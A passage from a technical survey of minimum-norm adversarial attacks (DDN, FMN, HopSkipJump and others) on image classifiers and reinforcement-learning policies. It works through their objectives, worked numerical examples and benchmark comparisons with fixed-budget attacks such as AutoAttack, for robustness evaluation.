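The step size falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, and the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. Rescaling the gradient removes the large swings in its size that made cross-entropy hard to use in penalty methods.

On the linear model with a true distance of 0.2, and without rounding, the radius first grows to 1.05. It then shrinks 33 times in a row, to 0.193, where the attack fails for the first time. After that, the radius alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One increase and one decrease multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each pair of steps shrinks it by 0.25%. By iteration 45, the smallest successful perturbation has length 0.2004.

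The choice of 5% comes from the rounding. A hundred consecutive decreases take the radius from 1 to about 0.006, or 1.5 grey levels, which is small enough to find a perturbation that changes one pixel by a single level, if one exists.

For an ordinary digit classifier, 100 iterations of DDN gave an average distance of 1.46. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached 1.40, but it used about 54,000 gradient computations per image and took 857 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for DDN. On ImageNet, DDN with 300 iterations found smaller perturbations than Carlini-Wagner (0.375 against 0.469 on average) and took half an hour instead of 35 hours.

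This made DDN fast enough to use in adversarial training. On digits, the resulting network kept 87.2% accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.5, compared with 67.3% for an earlier network. The earlier network had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, so the ℓ2 test put it at a disadvantage.

DDN still misses closer crossings on some robust networks. For that earlier network, its average distance was 1.84, while taking the smallest distance found by DDN, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool for each image gave an average of 1.69. DDN also works only for the ℓ2 norm. Pintor and colleagues point out that when the norm favours sparse changes, forcing δ to have exactly the chosen size at every step keeps the search from exploring nearby perturbations freely.

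### FMN: estimating the radius first

Pintor and colleagues designed the fast minimum-norm attack, FMN, to work for all four norms. Let L be the original class's lead over its best rival. FMN alternates between two steps.

The ε-step sets the radius, with one rule for each situation:

- If the search has not yet found an adversarial example, ε = ‖δ‖ + L/‖∇L‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. This adds the estimated remaining distance to the current size of δ.
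- If it has found one before but the current image is not adversarial, ε grows by a fraction γ.
- If the current image is adversarial, ε shrinks by the fraction γ, or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

The δ-step then moves δ in the direction that reduces L. If δ is larger than ε, the attack projects it back to size ε, then clips the pixels. Unlike DDN, FMN allows δ to be smaller than ε. Both γ and the step size decrease during the run, so the oscillations around the boundary shrink.

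In the linear model, the first estimate is 0 + 1/5 = 0.2, the exact distance, so FMN reaches the boundary in one iteration, while DDN needed more than 30. In a deep network, FMN starts from this kind of estimate but finds the distance mostly through later adjustments. FMN can also start from an image that the network already misclassifies, using ten rounds of binary search to bring it close to the boundary before the main search.

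The original comparison, from 2021, gave each attack about 1,000 passes per run and tuned its settings separately for every image. For ℓ2 attacks on four digit classifiers, the median distances were:

| Training of the classifier | FAB | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 1.36 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 (with DDN) | 2.62 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| Designed for provable robustness | 2.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

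The attacks' results are nearly the same on the ordinary network and differ most on the last one. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first iterations on that last network. FMN's advantage was greater for ℓ1 perturbations. In most cases, FMN came within 10% of its final distance in under 100 passes. The slowest case, ℓ1 perturbations of the provably robust network, took 631.

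Tuning for each image means running every attack 10 to 16 times and keeping the best result. With one setting for the whole dataset, FAB's median distance on the provably robust network rose from 2.97 to 16.30, and FMN's rose from 0.94 to 1.56. A single run with default settings can therefore give a distance several times too large.

### Tuning FMN and adapting a fixed-budget attack

Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, automated the tuning. They rebuilt FMN so that the user can choose:

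- the loss, which can be the lead, cross-entropy, or the lead divided by a difference between top scores
- the optimiser, which can be plain gradient descent, Adam or AdaMax
- the schedule for gradient descent's step size, which can be a smooth decay or a cut whenever progress stalls.

These choices give 12 configurations. For each one, HO-FMN tries 32 sets of numerical settings on a batch of images, looking for the set that gives the smallest median perturbation. The first eight sets are spread across the range of possible settings. HO-FMN then chooses the other 24 using a statistical model that predicts the median for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The attack still outputs the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

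Tuning one configuration took about 263 seconds with 128 images and 200 iterations per trial, so tuning all 12 would take nearly an hour. The best settings differ between networks, so each new network needs its own tuning.

Mura and colleagues tested ℓ∞ perturbations on nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a budget of 8/255. The best of three tuned configurations reduced robust accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points more than default FMN did. The loss that usually worked best divides the lead by a difference between scores, as ALMA does. The rebuilt attack leaves out FMN's first-order estimate of the distance so that it can use other losses. Leaving it out slowed the early iterations but made little difference to the final result.

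Running a fixed-budget attack at several budgets can also find a minimum distance. Mura and colleagues did this with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, using a binary search on the budget for each image. Four rounds took about 15 seconds for 128 images and found a median distance of 0.054. Tuned FMN found 0.053 in about 5 seconds, not counting the tuning.

APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in July 2026, does the search in a single run. It keeps APGD's gradient steps but gives each image its own radius, as FMN does. The first radius comes from the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. It then shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation when the attack succeeds and grows when the attack fails. These changes get smaller over time.

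The step size changes in proportion to the radius, since a step that suits a radius of 1 would jump across the whole allowed region at a radius of 0.05. At certain checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example so far. For ℓ1, APGDmin changes only some of the pixels at each step and projects δ onto the perturbations that satisfy both the size limit and the pixel range. A run of 500 iterations requires 1,000 forward and backward passes.

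Scionis and colleagues run APGDmin with two losses and several random starts, and combine it with other attacks, because no single attack is best for every image. They also warn that gradient-based attacks alone can't give a faithful result for a network with misleading gradients or non-differentiable parts.

### Searches that see only the answer

The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, needs no gradients or scores, only the network's answer to each query. It starts from an image that the network already answers differently, such as random noise or a picture from another class, and works inwards:

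1. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original image the same.
2. If the answer is still different from the original one, take a small step towards the original image.
3. Keep the new point if the answer is still different. Otherwise, go back and try another random direction.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much at that scale, and the attack takes smaller steps. The attack has converged when the steps towards the original image shrink to zero, and it then returns the final point.

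On digits, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, compared with 1.3 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.8 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet classifiers, its perturbations were smaller than Carlini-Wagner's. The attack also defeated defensive distillation and worked on two commercial image-recognition systems that Brendel and colleagues could only query.

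The attack needs many queries. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that it can take up to hundreds of thousands of updates, because it discards so many of its random steps. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) adds that a random walk of this kind is not guaranteed to converge.

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses its queries to estimate which way the boundary faces. It begins with a binary search between the original image and a misclassified one, which finds a point on the boundary. It then tests B small random shifts u₁, …, u_B from that point and computes

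direction ≈ (s₁u₁ + … + s_B u_B)/B,

where s is +1 if the shifted image gets a different answer from the original image and −1 if it gets the same one. The parts of the shifts that run along the boundary tend to cancel, while the parts that cross it add up. The attack moves in this direction, further into the misclassified region, and then uses binary search to return towards the original image until it reaches the boundary again.

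Suppose the search has reached (0.40, 0.30) on the vertical boundary from the DeepFool example, at a distance of 0.5 from the original image. The estimated direction is close to (1, 0), and a step of 0.1 leads to (0.50, 0.30). The straight line from there to the original image crosses the boundary at (0.40, 0.24), at a distance of 0.466. Repeating this brings the point closer to (0.40, 0).

If each round of HopSkipJump used 100 random shifts and 10 binary-search queries, 50 rounds would take 5,500 queries. Chen and colleagues report that the attack needs significantly fewer queries than earlier attacks that use only the model's answer. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries against several defences on digits. HopSkipJump has versions for ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

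Both attacks can end at a crossing that is only locally the nearest, and the starting image affects which crossing they find. They also assume that the same input always produces the same output. A policy that samples its actions breaks this assumption, so the search needs a fixed output, such as the policy's most probable action.

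## From wrong labels to changed actions: the objective for a policy

The searches described so far work on a deep Q-network without modification, with action values in place of class scores. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, writes the problem as

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to argmaxₐ Q(s + δ, a) ≠ argmaxₐ Q(s, a).

Here argmaxₐ means the action with the highest value, and s, as in most of this literature, is the observation the network receives.

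The minimum perturbation is harder to interpret for a policy than for a classifier. When a classifier labels an image correctly, any change of label is an error, so the size of the minimum perturbation is the distance to the nearest mistake. A policy's actions have no correct labels, and the action change caused by the smallest perturbation may be harmless.

### Any other action, a chosen action, or the worst one

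Korkmaz's constraint accepts any new action, so the search is untargeted. DeepFool solves the untargeted problem directly. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) applies DeepFool's step to action values and repeats it to build a single perturbation that changes the agent's action in most states.

The same problem appears in work on explaining policies. *STACHE* (2025) defines a "minimal counterfactual state" as the nearest state in which the policy acts differently. Its search considers only states of the environment, while an adversarial perturbation can produce an image the game would never show.

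A targeted search specifies the new action t in advance:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to Q(s + δ, t) > Q(s + δ, a) for every other action a.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) uses the Carlini-Wagner method for this, with the ℓ∞ norm. In one of its attacks, t is the action the agent least prefers in the current state. The search stops once the perturbation is smaller than 0.007, so the attack doesn't measure how much smaller the perturbation could have been.

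For a deep Q-network, the least preferred action is the one with the lowest estimated value. For a network that outputs probabilities, Lin and colleagues choose the least probable action, which may not be the most harmful.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) define an adversarial attack as a perturbation that raises the probability of the lowest-valued action. They apply the softmax function to the action values and minimise −log π(a_w | s + δ), where a_w is the lowest-valued action at s.

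Earlier attacks instead lowered the probability of the best action. Suppose the best, middle and worst actions have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A perturbation that changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 achieves that objective without making the worst action more likely.

Pattanaik and colleagues solve a fixed-budget version. They try random step lengths along one gradient direction and keep the step that leads to the action with the lowest value in the true state. The last detail matters because the perturbation changes only what the agent observes. If a* is the original action and a′ is the one the agent takes after the perturbation, the estimated cost is

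Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a′),

with both values taken at the unperturbed s.

They tested the attack on two small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. It reduced the return more than an attack modelled on that of Huang and colleagues. Even random noise did more damage than the Huang-style attack when they drew many samples and kept the most harmful one. These tasks have only a few input numbers, so random sampling covers the possibilities far better than it would for an image.

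### A changed action may cost nothing

Lin and colleagues illustrate the missing-label problem with two moments from a game of Pong. At step 84 the ball is close to the paddle, and a small perturbation changes the agent's action from up to down, so the agent misses the ball. At step 25 the ball is far away, and a perturbation has no effect on the reward. An untargeted search would count a changed action at either step as a success, even if the agent only switched between two equivalent actions.

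Suppose a policy has three actions with values 10, 9.9 and 2. Near the current observation, the gap between the first two changes by at most 5 per unit of ℓ2 perturbation, and the gap between the first and third by at most 40. These rates are the lengths of the gradient differences. The linear formula gives:

| New action | Action gap | Length of gradient difference | Distance | Cost of the switch |
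|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 9.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Value 2 | 8 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |

The minimum distance is 0.02, and a perturbation of that size costs the agent 1% of its expected return. The harmful switch costs 80% and is ten times as far away. (The 0.2 is the distance at which the third action draws level with the first. It must also overtake the second, which can raise the distance to about 0.226, depending on the angle between the gradients.)

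The nearest switch often loses the least value because the action gap appears in both columns, as the value lost by switching and as the numerator of the distance. If all the gradient differences had the same length, the nearest switch would always lose the least value. For the harmful action to be as close as the near-tie, its gap would have to change by 400 per unit of perturbation, 80 times as fast as the near-tie's gap.

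One remedy is to require a minimum cost τ:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a′) ≥ τ.

In the example, the distance is 0.02 for any τ up to 0.1 and about 0.2 for any τ above 0.1 and up to 8. No perturbation can lower the value of the chosen action by more than 8 in this state, because every action has a value of at least 2.

These estimates of harm are only as accurate as the network's action values. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that training has brought the values close to optimal, but acknowledge that nobody has proved this in general for deep networks. If the network has overestimated the value of its preferred action, a perturbation that switches to another one may help the agent.

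Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, proves a link between an optimal policy's decision boundary and the action gap g(s), the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in state s. If the optimal action values vary continuously with the state, then g(s) = 0 everywhere on the boundary. If every action value contains an error of at most ε, the choice of action can change only in states where g(s) ≤ 2ε, because at worst the best action's value falls by ε and its rival's rises by ε. In the example, errors below 0.05 can't change the choice, and errors below 4 can't raise the harmful action's value above the best action's.

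Pokou's theorem is about errors in action values, but the same arithmetic applies to a perturbed observation. If the perturbation δ changes each of the network's action values by at most ε, it can switch the action only where the gap between the network's two highest action values is at most 2ε.

The result about the boundary also helps to interpret a harmful switch between actions. Near the boundary of an optimal policy, the competing actions have almost the same value, so confusing two neighbouring states there does little harm. If a tiny perturbation makes a trained network choose a disastrous action, the network's estimates probably change much faster than the true values do. Alternatively, the small change in the image may represent a large change in the game, such as a ball in a different place.

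### Continuous actions need a threshold

A policy that controls a car or a robot often outputs real numbers, such as a steering angle or a set of joint torques. Almost any perturbation changes these numbers slightly, so there is no decision boundary to find. The search needs a rule for how large a change counts. Three natural choices are:

- action deviation: π(s + δ) differs from π(s) by at least τ
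- value loss: Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π(s + δ)) is at least τ
- constraint violation: π(s + δ) breaks a stated limit.

A car moving at 20 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle, must brake at 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 m/s² or more to stop in time. Its policy brakes at 6 m/s², and an ℓ2 perturbation of size r can reduce this by up to 4r. If a change of 0.1 m/s² counts as a different action, the minimum distance is 0.025. If the braking has to fall to the 5 m/s² limit, the distance is 0.25. A reported minimum distance for a continuous policy therefore means little without the threshold that defines a changed action.

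The threshold problem also arises in attacks that change an agent's actions during training to teach it a policy the attacker has chosen. An agent with infinitely many possible actions is unlikely to learn the chosen ones exactly. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore accepts any action within a "dissimilarity radius" of the chosen one.

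Action deviation is the easiest of the three to compute because it requires only the policy, but it doesn't measure the consequences of the changed actions. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several fixed-budget attacks, including one that maximises action deviation and one that maximises predicted safety cost. It notes that the first can strongly disturb a policy but isn't explicitly designed to raise the safety cost. *BadWAM* (2026), which attacks models that predict future observations as well as actions, reports action deviation and task success separately.

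Value loss requires a critic, a second network that estimates returns, and the choice of estimate matters. Tekgul and Marchal look for the smallest δ that lowers the critic's estimate of the state, V(s + δ), by at least α. But V(s + δ) is the value of a situation that the agent isn't in. A perturbation can make a steady robot look as if it is about to fall without changing how it moves. Tekgul and Marchal point out that a lower V doesn't necessarily lead to a worse action, and suggest maximising the change in the policy's output instead. On two simulated walking tasks, attacks that lower V needed an ℓ∞ budget of at least 0.2 to be effective.

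Pattanaik and colleagues come closer to the real loss by evaluating the new action in the true state, Q(s, π(s + δ)). However, they take their search direction from the full gradient of Q(s, π(s)) with respect to s. A false observation affects the value only by changing the action, but this gradient also includes the state's direct effect on the value. The search can therefore start in a poor direction, although checking each candidate in the true state keeps it from counting a loss that wouldn't occur there.

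### Random actions and stacked frames

Some policies choose actions at random, using the probabilities they output. For these policies, changing which action is most probable can have almost no effect. If actions worth 10, 9.9 and 2 have probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the expected value is 9.871. Swapping the first two probabilities changes the most probable action but lowers the expected value by only 0.001. Changing the original probabilities to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 lowers the expected value by 0.711, even though the most probable action stays the same.

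Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, therefore minimises the expected action value under the perturbed policy,

Σₐ π(a | s + δ) Q(s, a),

within a fixed budget. An attacker may not know Q, but Wang shows that the policy's own probabilities can replace it under one condition. If π(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/μ) for some positive μ, then log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a)/μ plus a constant. Minimising the expected value is then the same as minimising the expectation of log π(a | s). Wang derives the condition for optimal policies, so the substitution is less reliable for a poorly trained one.

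When a policy takes stacked frames as input, an attack must also specify which entries the perturbation δ may change. Four frames of 84 by 84 pixels give 28,224 entries, and the most general search can change them all independently. An attacker who intercepts a camera feed can't do this, because the agent has already stored the three older frames. Tekgul and Marchal avoid the problem by computing their perturbation in advance and adding it to each frame as it arrives. One version uses a different pattern for each position in the stack, and another repeats the same pattern.

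These restrictions can increase the distance. In the linear case, if the gradient has the same length in all four frames, allowing changes only to the newest frame doubles the ℓ2 distance. Repeating one pattern works poorly when the network relies on differences between frames, for example to judge the speed of a ball, because the repeated changes cancel. The unrestricted distance is suitable for measuring sensitivity, but it can make a real attack look easier than it is.

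### Replacing the changed action with lost return

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looks for directions in which a policy is unusually sensitive. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) Korkmaz rejects an initial definition based only on whether the action changes, because the new action may be no worse than the old one. Under that definition, a small shift along a vector v changes the action, while a random shift of the same size almost never does.

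The final definition uses the agent's return over a whole episode. A vector v is a high-sensitivity direction if, for some ε > 0:

- adding εv to every observation makes the expected return much lower
- adding εr to every observation leaves the expected return about the same, where r is a random vector as long as v.

In the three-action example, a direction that only switches the agent to the action worth 9.9 would probably fail this test, while one that repeatedly switches it to the action worth 2 would pass.

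Korkmaz proves that high-sensitivity directions exist for a simple linear policy. Each action a has a weight vector wₐ, and the policy chooses the action with the highest score wₐ·s. Suppose some action b gets no reward in many of the states where the best action gets a reward of 1. Then w_b is a high-sensitivity direction if the weight vectors have similar lengths and don't point in nearly the same direction, and if the best action's score exceeds the others by only a limited amount.

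Adding εw_b to the observation raises the score of b by ε‖w_b‖² and every other score by less than α times that amount, where α is below 1. If the score of b is less than d below the highest score, b becomes the highest-scoring action by the time ε reaches d/((1 − α)‖w_b‖²). The same shift works in every state where the gap is less than d, so one fixed shift can lead to the bad action repeatedly.

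Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, the actions' weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the best action's score is 0.5 higher than action b's. Shifting the input by 0.5 along w_b makes the two scores equal. A random shift of the same length typically changes each score by only about 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005.

Korkmaz uses minimum-perturbation attacks to find the direction of the nearest boundary in one state, scales the result to a fixed length, and adds it to the observations in other episodes. The return then shows whether this candidate direction is harmful. However, the definition doesn't set a threshold for "much lower", and it describes a direction over many states, not the distance from one observation to the nearest harmful action.

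### Why the smallest change at each step is not the worst attack

Action values are calculated on the assumption that the policy behaves normally after the first action. If an adversary keeps perturbing the observations, this assumption fails, and an action that looks nearly harmless can lead to a state where the next attack is easy.

Suppose a robot has three routes. With normal behaviour afterwards, they have these values:

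| Route | Value | Perturbation needed to make the robot choose it | Perturbation needed to cause a fall later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide path | 10 | None | More than 0.5 |
| Detour | 9 | 0.02 | More than 0.5 |
| Ledge | 9.9 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Searching for the smallest perturbation and searching for the lowest-valued action both send the robot on the detour. If each step's perturbation is limited to 0.05, neither search can do any more damage, and the return is 9. An adversary that plans ahead can use a perturbation of 0.04 to send the robot to the ledge and then one of 0.03 to make it fall, which reduces the return to 0. The ledge's value of 9.9 was correct only for a robot that could see properly while crossing it.

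Wang notes that finding the worst sequence of perturbations is itself a reinforcement learning problem, because each perturbation affects which states come next. Wang attacks each state separately to avoid this computation and because an attacker often has no access to the training environment. In their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) distinguish attacks that maximise an immediate change in the policy's output from attacks that minimise long-term reward. The second group includes adversaries trained over whole episodes.

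Lin and colleagues' "enchanting attack" combines planning with targeted perturbations. It tries to bring the agent to a chosen state within a given number of steps:

1. A video-prediction model forecasts where different sequences of actions would lead.
2. A planner samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 that end closest to the chosen state, and samples again around those.
3. The Carlini-Wagner method looks for a small perturbation that makes the agent take the first action in the best sequence.
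4. After the environment responds, the attack plans again from the new state.

In three of five Atari games, the attack reached randomly generated target states fewer than 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in the two games with many randomly appearing enemies, where the video predictions were less accurate. The success of such an attack therefore depends on both how predictable the environment is and how far each observation lies from a decision boundary.

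## Comparison with fixed-budget attacks

Most published tests of policies use fixed-budget attacks, as do the standard leaderboards for image classifiers. For the same amount of computation, a minimum-perturbation attack usually gives more information about how far inputs lie from a decision boundary. However, a fixed budget is hard to replace when measuring how much return an agent can lose over a whole episode.

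### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues used on Atari agents, takes a single step. With J as the measure of damage, it sets

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps of a smaller size α:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ))).

Here Proj moves δ back within the limit. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow curvature in the loss that FGSM misses. But the user has to choose α and the number of steps, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is.

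AutoAttack removes those choices. It runs four attacks in sequence with preset settings: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with a loss based on score differences, FAB, and Square, a random search that needs no gradients. The result is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under all four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by this number at one ε per norm.

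The amount of computation AutoAttack uses depends on the network, because it stops attacking an image once one attack succeeds. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used 195 forward and backward passes per image on a classifier that lost all its accuracy, and 7,566 on one that kept 77%.

### From five distances to a curve

Suppose a minimum-norm attack on policy A, run at five observations, finds distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.11. On policy B it finds 0.03, 0.04, 0.045, 0.05 and 0.055. The robustness curve at ε is the share of observations whose distance is greater than ε:

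| ε | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.015 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.06 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 0% | 0% |

One run of the minimum-perturbation attack on each policy fills the whole table, and would also fill rows for any other values of ε. A fixed-budget attack fills only one row per run. A binary search over ε with a fixed-budget attack would take seven runs to locate each distance to the nearest 0.001 in a range up to 0.128.

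Because the two curves cross, B ranks above A in a test at ε = 0.025 but below A in a test at ε = 0.06. Both results are correct, but either one is misleading on its own.

The area under the curve summarizes it without depending on a chosen ε. Each observation adds a strip whose height is one fifth and whose width is its distance, so the area equals the average distance, which is 0.05 for A and 0.044 for B. A has the larger area, but B does at least as well for budgets below 0.045, so B is the better policy if the camera's error never exceeds 0.03.

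An attack can only overestimate a distance, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. More computation can lower the measured curve but cannot raise it.

### Comparing attacks under equal conditions

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, often with different models, settings and numbers of steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its software wraps the target network, counts every pass and stops the attack at the limit. It also keeps the smallest successful perturbation found, since many implementations return only the last one. For fixed-budget attacks, it added a search over ε, which had to fit within the same limit.

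To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues first take the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. These distances give the best known curve. Let ε₀ be the budget at which that curve reaches zero, and ρ the network's accuracy without an attack. Then

optimality = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve),

with both areas measured up to ε₀. Suppose the five distances for policy A are the best known, so ε₀ is 0.11 and the best area is 0.05. Another attack finds 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09, and fails on the last observation. The failure counts as 0.11, which makes the area 0.056. With ρ = 1, the optimality is (0.11 − 0.056)/(0.11 − 0.05), or 90%. The score penalises both oversized perturbations and outright failures, whereas a median distance would miss many of the failures.

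Fixed-budget attacks with the added search can match or outperform minimum-norm attacks. For ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, the top four attacks were all fixed-budget methods with the search, led by a targeted form of APGD at 97.6%. The best minimum-norm attack, PDPGD, reached 90.8%. For ℓ2, the minimum-norm attack DDN and the fixed-budget APGD tied at 92.9%. The search takes extra time, though. The leading ℓ∞ attack ran for 626 seconds, compared with 285 for PDPGD.

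The choice of software mattered more than the choice of attack. APGD for ℓ1 scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. That library starts APGD from five random points instead of one, so the attack used up its passes before testing smaller budgets. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, the original APGD code scored 39.1%, while another library's version, which uses a different default loss, scored 97%. Several attacks crashed because of coding errors.

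Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its raw size doesn't set the step length, and all the top-ranked ones vary the step size. Every attack ran with its default settings, so a low score may reflect poor defaults as much as a poor method. No attack reached 100% on average, which is a reason to combine them.

### Minimum-norm ensembles against AutoAttack

In their July 2026 study, Scionis and colleagues build such combinations and compare them with AutoAttack. They test 30 defended classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each classifier and norm. Most of their seven minimum-norm solvers can start from random points as well as the original image, and all seven can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

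Running every attack would take a lot of computation, so a greedy procedure divides a limited number of passes among them. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly makes the addition that most raises average optimality per pass. Scionis and colleagues used 17 classifiers to choose ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, and kept 13 for testing. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a user can stop early and resume later.

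AutoAttack doesn't return distances. To draw a curve for it, they ran it at ten budgets per classifier and joined the points with straight lines. On the 13 held-out classifiers, the ensembles with 12,000 passes compared with it as follows:

| Norm | Average optimality, ensemble | Average optimality, AutoAttack | Ensemble at least as good, whole curve | Ensemble at least as good, standard ε | Average lead at standard ε, in percentage points |
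|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 97.8% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 |
| ℓ2 | 99.6% | 97.1% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 99.2% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 |

The ℓ2 result is the clearest. For one ImageNet classifier, robust accuracy at the standard budget was 20.3% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard method, and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack overstated that classifier's robustness by almost five percentage points. With 4,000 passes, the ensemble already matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers at that budget.

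For ℓ∞ at the standard budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average and used less computation, taking between 192 and 6,691 passes. Someone who only needs the result at that budget has little reason to switch to a minimum-perturbation attack. However, drawing a curve across budgets with AutoAttack requires a separate run for each point.

The optimality columns slightly favor the ensembles, because the best known curve comes from the same pool as they do. AutoAttack has a slight advantage at the standard ε, since the procedure chose the ensembles for whole curves rather than for that point.

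Rankings of defences also depended on the budget ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by five or more ranks as ε varied, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Some of this movement probably means little, because the classifiers' accuracies are close together at very small or very large budgets, and a handful of images can change the order. Scionis and colleagues found a single pair of defences under ℓ∞ that swapped places only beyond the standard budget.

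The norm changed the ranking even more. Each defence's score is the area under its curve divided by the area for a hypothetical classifier that has, for each image, the largest distance found in any model. The CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first for ℓ∞ had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and it ranked 16th for ℓ2.

Evaluators can also use the curves to reject a new defence early, which saves computation. If its curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the new defence can only widen the gap. This settles only which defence does better in the benchmark. The established defence's true curve may also be lower than the measured one, so the new defence could still be more robust.

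Scionis and colleagues name three limits. The best attack curve and the ranking of defences depend on which attacks and models are in their pools. Building the ensembles required running every attack on the reference models beforehand, and the 12,000 passes do not include those runs. The attack pool, unlike AutoAttack, has no gradient-free attack to catch defences that only hide their gradients. All the tests used image classifiers, and none of the policy benchmarks described below has a comparable study.

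### When the budget should come first

Adversarial training is the most common use of a fixed budget. It adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the average of

max J(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner problem of adversarial training is the fixed-budget problem, and training has to solve it for every batch. A few PGD steps give a usable solution. A minimum-norm search would stop just past the decision boundary. For the most fragile inputs, the perturbation it finds would be far smaller than ε, and a larger one within the budget can do much more damage.

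For policies, even a well-chosen ε can be too large in some states and too small in others. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, it can recover from heavily corrupted observations. On the bridge, the same corruption makes the task impossible, and the agent gets no reward to learn from. If the budget is small enough for the bridge, the agent learns little from the attack anywhere else.

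Their remedy sets the attack strength separately in each state, so that a policy adapted to the attack can still recover a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case return and the normal one. If an action is worth 10 normally and 0 under the worst attack, α = 0.3 allows only attacks under which the policy can still get at least 3. A second network estimates the expected return at each strength. Policies trained with intermediate values of α did better across a range of perturbation sizes than policies trained with a fixed or random radius.

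A fixed budget also suits threats of known size. If a position sensor is accurate to within half a metre, the designer needs to know how the policy behaves under errors up to that size. Some defences use the budget directly. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies agents that know ε, or an upper bound on it. Such an agent lists the true states consistent with its observations and takes the action with the highest worst-case value across them. In two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from applying this rule at test time rather than from training. On one of the grids, the rule made the agent too cautious when there was no attacker.

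### The worst return over an episode

The remaining case is an attacker who plans ahead, for whom choosing the smallest perturbation at each step fails. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* formalizes this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. To the usual states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, it adds a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show in state s. B(s) typically contains every point within ε of s. The adversary picks ŝ from B(s), and the policy π acts on ŝ.

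For a fixed policy, the lowest return the adversary can cause from state s satisfies

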